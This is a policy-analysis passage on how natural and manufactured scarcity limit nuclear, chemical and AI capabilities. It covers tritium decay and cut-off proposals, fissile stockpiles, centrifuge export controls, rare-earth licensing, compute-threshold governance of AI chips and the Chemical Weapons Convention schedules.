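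Physics requires anyone starting from ore to separate isotopes, but it does not require a large or expensive plant. A diffusion plant was hard to hide because it used as much power as a city, whereas a modern plant of the same capacity needs a fiftieth of the electricity. Part of the barrier that looked natural in 1950 therefore came from the limits of engineering at the time.

### A stock that disappears

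Tritium is a stronger case of restraint by nature, because decay limits how long anyone can keep it as well as how easily they can get it. Most advanced warheads contain a few grams of tritium, which increases their explosive yield. After t years, the share of a stock that remains is

2^(−t/12.3)

which is 94.5 per cent after one year, 50 per cent after 12.3 years and 24 per cent after 25 years. Nobody can slow this down by storing the gas more carefully.

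A country that wants to keep a constant stock of tritium must replace the 5.5 per cent that decays each year. In the mid-1990s the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research in the United States estimated that an American arsenal of about 10,000 warheads needed roughly 2.2 kilograms of new tritium a year. With steady production, a stock levels off at about 18 times annual output, because by then as much decays each year as the reactors make.

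The United States makes its tritium in two civilian power reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee, by exposing rods containing lithium to neutrons. The first harvest, in 2007, was 223 grams. Beldio expects the two reactors to produce about 3,400 grams in their latest 18-month cycle, and reports that the designers think 5,800 grams is possible. At 3,400 grams per cycle, the reactors could maintain a stock of about 40 kilograms indefinitely. If production stopped, about 10 kilograms would be left after 25 years.

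Tritium receives less legal attention than uranium or plutonium. It is not a nuclear material under international safeguards rules, so the IAEA does not account for it as it does for fissile material. US law does not class it as special nuclear material either, which is one reason the government can make it for weapons in a civilian power station.

### The "tritium factor"

In 1988 the last American reactor that made tritium for weapons shut down because of safety problems. Plants for making plutonium and highly enriched uranium were also idle. *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials* (Smith, *Washington Post*, 1989) reported that the Department of Energy wanted up to $52 billion over 20 years for new and upgraded weapons plants. Environmental and arms-control groups saw a chance to save the money and reduce the number of weapons, particularly as Soviet production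 reactors were also old and unsafe.

That December the Nuclear Control Institute and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences held a workshop on the idea. As the Academy's *The Tritium Factor* describes it, the United States and the Soviet Union would stop making tritium and reduce their arsenals at the rate the remaining tritium decayed. This rate, about 5.5 per cent a year, was the "tritium factor".

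J. Carson Mark, a former director of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, argued that decay would give negotiators a "built-in deadline". Arms talks can normally drag on while both arsenals stay intact, but under a tritium cut-off, each year without a deal would leave both sides with less tritium for their warheads. The Nuclear Control Institute estimated that up to half of the 25,000 American and Soviet warheads would have to be retired, which is about what one half-life of tritium decay would require.

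The historian Jeremy Brecher made the case as satire in *New Security Threat Disclosed*, a mock memo from about February 1989 that warns the incoming Secretary of Defense about the danger of disarmament. The memo explains that tritium decays equally fast on both sides of the Iron Curtain, and that this is "a law of nature that requires no verification". A promise to stop producing tritium would still need verification. Brecher addressed this separately by pointing out that making tritium takes a vast industrial complex, and that intelligence agencies would hardly want to admit they could not spot one.

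Some supporters of arms control opposed the tritium cut-off. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Federation of American Scientists backed a ban on making plutonium, but thought that cutting off tritium might not affect American and Soviet weapons equally. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory argued that a country could evade the cut-off by designing weapons with little or no tritium, or by secretly making a small but useful amount in reactors that powered cities or ships. Linton Brooks of the National Security Council called the plan "a technical solution to a political problem". He argued that if fewer weapons made the country safer, the two governments could agree on that directly, and if fewer weapons did not make it safer, he saw no reason to let tritium's decay force a reduction.

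The two governments never adopted the plan, but the United States then made no tritium for about 15 years. Declassified US figures show that its stockpile fell from roughly 23,200 warheads in 1988 to 10,000 in 2003, or 43 per cent of the earlier total. Decay alone would have left the same percentage of the tritium, but the match is a coincidence. Most of the cuts came by 1994, when the stockpile was down to about 11,000 although decay would have allowed more than 16,000. The Cold War had ended, and tritium from dismantled warheads kept the rest supplied, so the cuts made the shortage bearable but were not forced by it. When the surplus began to run down, the government resumed making tritium rather than retire the remaining warheads.

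### Kelley's freeze and the objections to it

In 2020 Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, revived the idea in an essay for SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm. He proposed a tritium cut-off treaty as an alternative to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright but has no nuclear-armed signatories. A freeze would not require immediate disarmament. For the first year or so, governments could refresh most of their warheads from reserves. After that, each would have to use its shrinking supply on fewer and fewer weapons, and would find it harder to justify new submarines and missiles to carry them. Any state could withdraw if it thought the arrangement was failing. Kelley estimated that after 25 years 75 per cent of the weapons that use tritium could be gone.

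This estimate applies the decay curve directly to warheads, so it assumes governments start with little tritium to spare. In the 1990s American planners kept a five-year reserve. A reserve of that size would delay the first forced cuts by about five years but would not change the rate of cuts afterwards.

Kelley proposes that the IAEA account for tritium much as it does for uranium and plutonium, and that tritium detectors be added to the air-sampling network that detects nuclear tests. Decay would make inspection easier in one respect, because a secret stockpile would lose half its tritium in 12 years and a violator would have to keep producing more. Civilian trade in tritium, for uses such as illuminated signs and medical work, is also small enough to monitor.

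Secret production is nonetheless a serious problem, because the quantities that matter are tiny. In *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, Kalinowski and Colschen (1995) designed a control system to cover every route by which more than one gram of tritium could be diverted in a year. The Watts Bar reactors make over 2,000 times that much. Heavy-water power reactors also produce tritium as an unwanted by-product, and fusion power stations, if built, would handle far more. Inspectors would have to detect the diversion of a gram or two from flows of many kilograms.

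A small reactor could also make enough tritium for a small arsenal. Park and Glaser (2024), in *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production*, calculated that North Korea's Experimental Light Water Reactor, which started up in October 2023, could make 48 to 82 grams of tritium from a core loaded in a single batch. That is at most a fortieth of what the United States gets from one cycle at Watts Bar, but North Korea has far fewer warheads to supply.

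Some nuclear weapons do not need tritium. The bombs of 1945 used none, and Kelley accepts that India and Pakistan may also have weapons without it. Those two countries would be the hardest to persuade to join a freeze because they are also adding to their fissile material. A freeze that disarmed only the owners of advanced warheads would give everyone else a relative advantage. The owners could try to redesign their warheads, but they would be reluctant to rely on new designs without explosive tests. Loy (2025), in *How Military Tritium Production in Civilian Reactors Can Further Non-proliferation Goals*, therefore wants to tie arrangements for tritium to the ban on nuclear testing.

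A warhead without tritium may still explode. In Kelley's example, the yield of the British Trident warhead would drop from about 100 kilotons to 0.3 without tritium, which Kelley calls militarily insignificant. That is probably right for an attack on protected missile silos. But 0.3 kilotons equals 300 tonnes of TNT, and the Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that a one-kiloton explosion in a city could kill tens of thousands of people. Kalinowski and Colschen also found that removing all tritium would greatly reduce the yields of the American arsenal, which falls short of disabling it. Tritium decay would leave a less useful arsenal with its fissile material intact.

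The proposal depends on governments keeping the ban and on others being able to check that they do. In *Tritium's Challenge to Disarmament Irreversibility* (2026), Rahman supports Kelley's treaty but warns that states could make tritium secretly in research reactors or accelerators, block inspections or falsify their data. Rahman wants the freeze to be part of a wider system that also covers the rest of the nuclear fuel cycle. The political conditions for such a system have worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and SIPRI reports that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals.

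Production is also rising. France announced in 2024 that it would make tritium for its warheads in two civilian reactors at Civaux. Loy sees some benefit in this, because outsiders can estimate a civilian power station's output much more easily than a secret military reactor's. Beldio reasons from the same half-life as Kelley but favors the opposite policy. Since the American arsenal would decline without fresh tritium whatever the government intended, Beldio wants enough production capacity to support a larger arsenal.

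The removed-enforcement test therefore gives different results for different countries. If every control on tritium ended, a group without a reactor could buy or steal some, but would have to find more within a few years. A state with suitable reactors could keep itself supplied indefinitely. Decay steadily reduces a country's existing stock, but leads to disarmament only if the country decides not to make more.

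### Stocks that do not decay

Fissile materials last so much longer that decay has no practical effect on them.

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 25 years | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tritium | 12.3 years | 24 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,100 years | 99.93 per cent | 99.7 per cent |
| Uranium-235 | 700 million years | over 99.99999 per cent | over 99.99999 per cent |

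IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) updates the world stockpile figures and shows how much of each material is available for weapons. The uranium figures leave out material already used in reactors. Many figures are independent estimates with wide margins of error, because several governments publish nothing.

| Tonnes at the start of 2025 | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium |
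|---|---|---|
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
| Total | 1,240 | 570 |

Over 25 years, decay will remove about 100 kilograms from the 140 tonnes of plutonium in the first row, assuming nearly all of it is plutonium-239. Decay will remove less than 30 grams of uranium-235 from the 1,100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium.

"Not available for weapons" describes the material's legal status rather than its physical properties. It covers material that a country produced outside its weapons programme or has promised not to use in weapons. Most of the 430 tonnes of plutonium came from civilian reactor fuel, including 116.8 tonnes in Britain, 99.5 tonnes in France and 44.4 tonnes that belong to Japan. At the IAEA's threshold of eight kilograms per weapon, 430 tonnes is enough for more than 50,000 weapons. International inspectors or foreign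 monitors cover only 165 tonnes of it. Less than 8 of the 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium is under international safeguards.

A treaty that banned the production of fissile material for weapons would therefore not reduce existing stocks. Diplomats have discussed one for decades without much progress. A ban would be most useful against countries that are still adding to their stocks. India and Pakistan are doing so, Israel probably is, and North Korea has the ability to.

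Governments can get rid of fissile material, and this is fairly easy with uranium because mixing isotopes is much simpler than separating them. Over about 20 years, ending in 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, and American power stations bought the diluted uranium as fuel.

Plutonium is harder to dispose of, and the effort to do so has collapsed. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of plutonium from their weapons programmes, but the United States never finished the factory that was meant to turn its share into reactor fuel. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016. In May 2025 the United States cancelled its replacement plan, which was to dilute and bury the plutonium, and offered the material to industry instead. Russia formally left the agreement that October. France has announced that it will use material from the warheads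 it retired in the 1990s to build new ones as needed.

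## Are special alloys, rare earths and advanced chips scarce by nature?

Most of the cost of enriching uranium now comes from the plant and its machines, and the best machines use alloys and fibres that only a few companies make. The elements in these materials are common, as are the rare earths in magnets for cars and missiles and the silicon in the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). A government can restrict the alloys and fibres, the magnets and the chips because few firms can make them from the raw materials. Nobody needs an AI chip to build a nuclear weapon, but chips and rare earths are the best current evidence of how much control manufacturing scarcity gives a government, and for how long.

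### Alloys and fibres on the control lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting governments formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, published its first guidelines in 1978, covering goods designed specially for nuclear use. In 1992 it added a second list for *dual-use* goods, which have both industrial and nuclear uses. The group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* traces the change to a secret weapons programme that had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build listed ones. The programme was Iraq's, and inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War.

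The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) apply to items that "could make a major contribution" to a nuclear explosive, to nuclear fuel work outside international safeguards, or to nuclear terrorism. These include certain very strong metals and fibres, such as maraging steel and high-strength carbon fibre. Maraging steel is mostly iron, with nickel, cobalt and molybdenum added. Manufacturers also use it for fencing blades and golf clubs. High-strength carbon fibre is mainly carbon and is also used in aircraft and racing bicycles.

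Mines produce millions of tonnes of nickel a year, and carbon is abundant. Turning them into material that is consistently strong, pure and uniform is difficult, and takes expensive equipment and a lot of practice. Few companies make the best grades, because the civilian market for them is small. This makes export control easier, because officials have to persuade or compel only a few firms. But a licensing officer cannot tell from a shipment of steel what the customer will do with it, and so has to judge the customer.

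### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

These controls matter less if a country can enrich uranium without the controlled materials. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines this possibility through the history of the gas centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium in modern plants. Kemp teaches nuclear engineering at MIT and previously advised the US State Department on nonproliferation.

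The study covered about twenty countries. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp's team traced the history of 21 centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, and analysed what the technology requires. Kemp also drew on formerly secret American and British government studies of the same problem.

Kemp concluded that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help and without any material that export controls could cover. A small secret plant would also be very hard to detect. Technology had once been a real barrier, but that barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary manufacturing improved while the requirements stayed the same. Nextgov's *Expert* reports that 14 of the countries succeeded with a minimum of people and equipment, which Kemp thought many or most developing countries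 could now match. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, by Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, gives a slightly different count from the same article: 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help, and several of the others could have done so.

The scarcity of special alloys therefore limits only countries that want high-performance machines. A government willing to use a larger number of slower machines does not need the alloys, so their scarcity provides very little protection against it, even if few companies make them.

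Libya and Iraq were exceptions to the pattern. Weak political and bureaucratic institutions caused Libya's program to fail, and possibly Iraq's too. MIT News quotes Kemp saying that the hard part left is knowing "how to run a research and development program". A lack of that knowledge is also a form of manufacturing scarcity, but export controls did not create it and smuggling cannot fully fix it. Libya bought centrifuge designs and parts and still could not build a working plant.

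Kemp's finding helps to explain why the number of countries with enrichment plants has held steady at fourteen. If most countries could build a plant but few have, most must not want one. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges independently and never built weapons. Kemp thinks such countries are content to hold the capability in reserve, or value trade and alliances more than a bomb. Jenkins adds that only nine members of the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty were known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work, and that seven had stopped well short of a weapon. Kemp therefore wants governments to put more effort into addressing the security fears and desire for status that lead countries to seek nuclear weapons.

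However, Kemp studied only countries that started a programme. The research would have missed a government that never started one because its engineers advised in 1975 that centrifuges were too difficult, or that nobody would sell them the parts. Some of the early successes were also in rich industrial countries, so they are weaker evidence that a poor country could do the same. The formerly secret government studies give some support to that conclusion, because those governments had good reason to find out how easy the technology was.

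### Delay, cost and exposure

Defenders of export controls draw a different lesson from the same history. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* says that material and technology from foreign suppliers played a prominent part in the known cases of nuclear proliferation. It classes all of these cases as export control failures and treats them as a reason to strengthen the controls. The trouble so many countries took to buy abroad suggests that even a determined country needs some foreign supplies. Kemp could answer that the imports saved time but were not essential, but defenders want the controls to prevent that time saving.

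Pakistan and Iran give a rough idea of how long export controls can delay a uranium enrichment programme. Pakistan began its programme in the mid-1970s, when few governments controlled dual-use goods, using designs stolen from Urenco. It was enriching uranium on a small scale by 1978. Iran bought designs and sample parts from the Pakistani smuggling network in 1987, but did not get beyond experiments until 2006, fourteen years after the dual-use list took effect. Export controls account for only part of the difference, because Iran was also recovering from a war with Iraq and later suspended its work during negotiations with European governments.

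Controls can also expose a buyer, because a country that cannot order openly has to rely on middlemen. In October 2003 the American and British governments had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Intelligence agencies had penetrated the network selling the parts. Two months after the seizure, Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Years of sanctions and secret talks had prepared the way, but the seizure made it much harder for the Libyan government to deny what it was doing.

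CISSM (2023), a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, concludes that efforts to deny technology "have slowed but rarely stopped" determined countries. It adds that denial has also encouraged countries to develop the technology themselves, a drawback that defenders of denial tend to leave out. Once countries have developed the technology, later controls have less effect.

Kemp does not dispute that controls cause delay. Nextgov reports that he would keep them because they hinder the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to a weapon, and Jenkins stresses that a country without foreign help must take time to find and fix its own faults. The disagreement is over how much to expect from controls. In Iran, they allowed time for diplomacy, including a 2015 agreement that limited enrichment for some years, but they did not keep Iran from learning to enrich uranium. In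 June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

### Why rare earths are not rare

The rare earths are 17 metallic elements. Cerium, the most common, is about as abundant in the earth's crust as copper. In *Rare Earths*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary, Johnston (2026) calls the rare earths "relatively abundant" but notes that deposits rich enough to mine are less common than those of most other minerals. Johnston estimates world reserves at more than 85 million tonnes, over 200 times what mines produced in 2025.

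Prices also show that geology has little to do with the problem. In 2025, a kilogram of cerium oxide cost $1.71 and a kilogram of neodymium oxide, which magnet makers use, cost $73. American mines produced ore concentrate containing 51,000 tonnes of rare earth oxides, worth $240 million, or less than $5 per kilogram of oxide.

China mined 69 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2025 but has only about half of the known reserves. Brazil has about a quarter of the reserves but mined only 0.5 per cent of the total. China's share of refining is even higher than its share of mining, at more than 90 per cent, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

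Rare earths are hard to refine because they occur together in the same ore and react in almost the same way. Separating uranium isotopes is a harder version of this problem. Rare earths are different elements, so chemistry can separate them, but refiners have to repeat the process many times and dispose of waste that is often radioactive. China spent decades building plants and training chemists for this work, while other countries closed their plants because Chinese refiners charged less and environmental rules at home were stricter.

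Johnston's figures show how little rare-earth refining the United States had left in 2021, when its mines produced 42,400 tonnes and its plants turned out only 120 tonnes of refined compounds and metals. The country was exporting its ore and buying back the products. By 2025 refined output had reached 8,900 tonnes, though this was still only about a sixth of what the mines produced. A country with ore and money can therefore rebuild the industry within years. Rebuilding takes longer for the heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, which magnets need to withstand heat and which are in short supply outside China.

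### How China turned refining into leverage

In 2023 China banned the export of its technology for processing and refining rare earths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. The ban was meant to limit the number of refiners, much as Urenco's secrecy rules keep centrifuge designs from the operators of its plants.

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. In October it announced controls on five more, and rules covering products that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long used the same kind of rule for semiconductors.

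China suspended the October measures for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, before the measures had fully taken effect. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The April licences remain in force, although China has started to give selected exporters general licences that cover many shipments.

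China has restricted other metals too, banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in 2024. These metals go into chips, optics and ammunition. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), an article in the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, reports that this ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, but that a ban on sales to American military users remains in place.

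A licence gives an official something to bargain with in each case. When reporters asked about licences for European buyers in October 2026, China's commerce ministry offered to keep helping those buyers and said it hoped Europe would do the same for Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell 82 per cent in the first half of 2026, and presented the fall as a sign of how much Japan depends on China.

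Rare earths cost little compared with the disruption a shortage can cause. The United States spent $165 million on imports of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, about the price of two modern fighter jets, though this leaves out the rare earths inside imported motors and electronics. The magnets in a car may need only a few dollars' worth of dysprosium, but the factory cannot finish the car without them.

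China has about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth refining capacity, close to the share of uranium output that the Combined Development Trust held in 1945. The Trust could not stop the Soviet bomb, because a weapons programme needs so little ore. Carmakers and electronics firms, however, need thousands of tonnes of rare earths every year, and refiners outside China cannot replace its supply. Export licensing of rare earths is therefore powerful against a whole economy but much weaker against one small military project, which might need only a few kilograms and could buy them through a third country.

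Restricting rare-earth exports also tends to weaken the exporter's leverage. In 2010 Chinese shipments to Japan stopped for about two months during a dispute over a fishing boat, and prices soared. Japan paid for a new supply from Lynas, an Australian company that refines in Malaysia, and high prices revived the Mountain Pass mine in California. But prices then collapsed, and the mine's owner filed for bankruptcy in 2015. Private investors had learned that China could undercut them, which is one reason new refineries outside China now usually depend on government money. Japan was still short of dysprosium fifteen years after the 2010 stoppage.

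If China ended all its licensing, foreign buyers could order as much as the refineries produce. Other countries have the ore to replace China's supply if it stopped exporting altogether, but doing so would take them years. Under the removed-enforcement test, rare earths are therefore clearly a case of manufacturing scarcity, which China exploits through law.

### AI chips and the comparison with uranium

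Silicon is the second most abundant element in the earth's crust, but the most advanced chips are among the hardest products to manufacture. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of those used for AI. It prints the finest circuit patterns with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Two South Korean firms and one American firm make nearly all of the fast memory that the chips need. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have limited exports of the machines used to make them.

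This concentration has led to *compute governance*, the regulation of AI through the computing power it uses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are detectable, governments can deny people access to chips, regulators can count them and measure the computation they perform, and only a few companies make chips. Writers on the subject often compare chips with uranium, to which the same points apply. Chips and enriched uranium both have a physical location, unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy.

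Plant operators measure enrichment in separative work units, and AI developers similarly measure training in *floating-point operations*, or individual arithmetic steps. Large AI data centres, like the old diffusion plants, use as much electricity as a city, so both are hard to hide. Chips also go out of date within a few years as faster ones appear, so a country's stock loses much of its value if it cannot buy more. A stock of tritium also has to be replenished, because tritium decays far faster than plutonium.

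The comparison is weaker in other respects. Inspectors can measure how far a sample of uranium has been enriched, but they cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending films. The chip's user may also be renting it from another continent. Companies buy AI chips by the million for ordinary business, whereas few civilian users ever needed highly enriched uranium. Every nuclear weapon needs its own fissile material, but a trained AI model is a file, and whoever steals or downloads it can run as many copies as their hardware allows without repeating the training.

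### A requirement that keeps shrinking

The most serious difference is that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls every year, as researchers find better algorithms and training data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate of this decline in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

They first needed a single scale for ability, because developers soon outgrow individual tests. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's ability and the difficulty of the test. Since many models had taken several of the same tests, a computer could work out both sets of numbers together. The researchers then related ability to training with the equation

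C = k ln F + b

where C is the model's ability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much ability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same ability falls by a factor of

e^(Δb/k)

Ho and colleagues found Δb to be 0.297 for the leading models and k to be 0.168, which gives a factor of about six.

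The figure is uncertain, mainly because the researchers could estimate k only from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first generation implies a fall of about fivefold a year, the second about fourfold, and the third twentyfold, which they themselves find suspicious. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Other methods give somewhat lower estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects two more results. The computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, better algorithms cut the cost of running language models at a fixed score on a science test about 3.2-fold a year. These figures measure different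 things over different periods, but all show a steep fall.

Even the slower rates soon make a large difference. About 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take three months to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, if each chip achieved 40 per cent of its top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table shows how many H100s would be enough to train an equally capable model in later years.

| Years later | H100 chips for three months, if the need halves each year | H100 chips for three months, if it falls sixfold each year |
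|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 16,000 | 5,300 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 150 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 4 |

A government could hope to keep track of every group of 32,000 chips. It has little chance of finding four.

A piece of uranium-235 or plutonium that is too small cannot sustain a chain reaction, because too many neutrons escape through its surface. Weapon designers have reduced the amount they need since 1945, but the IAEA still measures its thresholds in kilograms. If the agency's threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 had fallen by a factor of six each year, it would be about three grams after five years.

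The last row of the table is probably exaggerated. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help mostly in very large training runs and do little, or even harm, in small ones. If so, someone with four chips could not use the methods that worked for a company with thousands. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this and assumed that the rate of improvement is the same at every scale.

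### What falling needs mean for controls on chips

Figures from the AI company Anthropic have made the issue more urgent. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable models in the world. Outsiders had generally assumed much higher figures, and so had credited more of the progress to chips and less to algorithms.

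California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic supported that threshold as a starting point but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to remarks by its co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring in more of Anthropic's own models than of most competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about 15 months of progress. If it only halves each year, the cut makes up for a little over three years. In either case, a threshold set in operations has to keep falling to cover the same abilities, and each cut will bring in more companies and universities.

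The disclosure set off an argument about international agreements. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for proposals that depend on monitoring computing power (*backslashN's Shortform*). One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments were watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them. Another user thought secret projects would now be easier than Plan A assumed, so any pause in AI development could not last as long.

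Vladimir Nesov replied that the outcome depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods discovered since would reduce this to 10²⁶. That would still require tens of thousands of chips, which inspectors could find. But another year or two of progress at the rates in the table would weaken this answer considerably.

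Access to chips still determines which companies lead. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. The company needs chips to test new ideas, carry out the final training run and serve its customers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. Better algorithms also help the leaders, who can run them on far more chips than anyone else has. Restricting a rival's chips can therefore keep it behind the leading companies while the restriction lasts, but the rival will still reach any fixed level of ability some years later.

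Some of the companies have therefore begun to discuss limiting what models can do instead of what goes into them. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each laboratory stop at agreed levels of *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that it ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Such a limit would not become outdated as algorithms improve, but regulators would have to measure the models themselves, which they could do only if a company let them in or they already knew that a model existed.

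## How does law make a common chemical scarce, and for how long?

Unlike enriched uranium or advanced chips, the chemicals that could go into a chemical weapon come from thousands of firms. Most of these chemicals are also used to make ordinary products such as plastics, pesticides and medicines, so governments have had to make them scarce by law.

It is hard to measure how well this works for chemical weapons, because attempts to make them are rare and governments keep much of what they know secret. Illegal drugs provide far better evidence, because governments restrict their precursors in much the same way and the drug trade leaves a long record of prices, purity and hospital admissions.

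### A ban on purposes, backed by lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and nearly every country has joined it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections and publishes its definition of a chemical weapon. Under that definition, a toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

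Using a chemical as a weapon can therefore be illegal even if the chemical is not on a list. Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's lists, and water companies all over the world disinfect drinking water with it. Dropping it on a town still breaks the Convention, and OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force did this in 2018.

Nobody could check the purpose of every drum of chemicals, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must report. The listing criteria in its *Annex on Chemicals* take account of civilian use as well as danger. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains the trade rules for each list.

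| | Danger | Lawful use | Sales to countries outside the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past use as a weapon, or high potential for it | Little or none | Forbidden |
| Schedule 2 | Significant risk as a weapon or precursor | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Forbidden |
| Schedule 3 | Past use as a weapon, or a risk as a weapon or precursor | Often in large commercial quantities | Allowed if the buyer certifies the use and promises not to pass the chemical on |

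The strictest rules apply to the chemicals that industry needs least. A gas that killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers still need large amounts of it.

Governments declare which plants make, process or use scheduled chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit a fraction of those plants each year to check the declarations. The visits are cooperative, and inspectors do not treat them as investigations. A government that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that country at very short notice, and the suspected government may not refuse. No government demanded one in the Convention's first 25 years. Members must also make it a crime for people and companies to do what the Convention forbids states to do.

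The schedules have only a few dozen entries, but one entry can cover a family of related chemicals. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook lists 2,236 scheduled chemicals that governments declared between 1997 and 2023.

The schedules can still fall behind. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent of a type that no schedule then covered. The weapon was already illegal because the ban depends on a chemical's purpose, but governments had no duty to declare chemicals of that type until June 2020, when the first additions to the schedules took effect.

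### What the Australia Group adds

In early 1984, United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. According to the Australia Group's *History*, Iraq had obtained at least some of the precursors and materials through legitimate trade. Few countries controlled precursor exports, so a government with money could order the chemicals from foreign companies. This is about the closest historical case to a test of how easy precursors are to get without enforcement.

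Several countries then began to require export licences, but their rules differed and buyers soon tried to get round them. At Australia's suggestion, fifteen countries met in Brussels in June 1985 to align their rules. The Australia Group now has 42 countries and the European Union as participants, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*.

The group's members have agreed on common lists of goods that need an export licence. The lists cover manufacturing equipment, biological agents and chemicals, including some precursors that the Convention's schedules leave out. Licensing also lets officials stop a shipment before it leaves, whereas most trade declarations under the Convention are annual totals. Officials refuse a licence only if they have a particular concern that the goods will end up in a weapons programme.

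Membership in the Australia Group involves no legal obligations. The formal guidelines its members adopted in 2002 are not legally binding either, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*. Critics object that the group restricts peaceful trade between countries that have already renounced chemical and biological weapons, and that this conflicts with the promise of technical exchange in the treaty banning biological weapons. The members reply that licensing supports both that treaty and the one banning chemical weapons.

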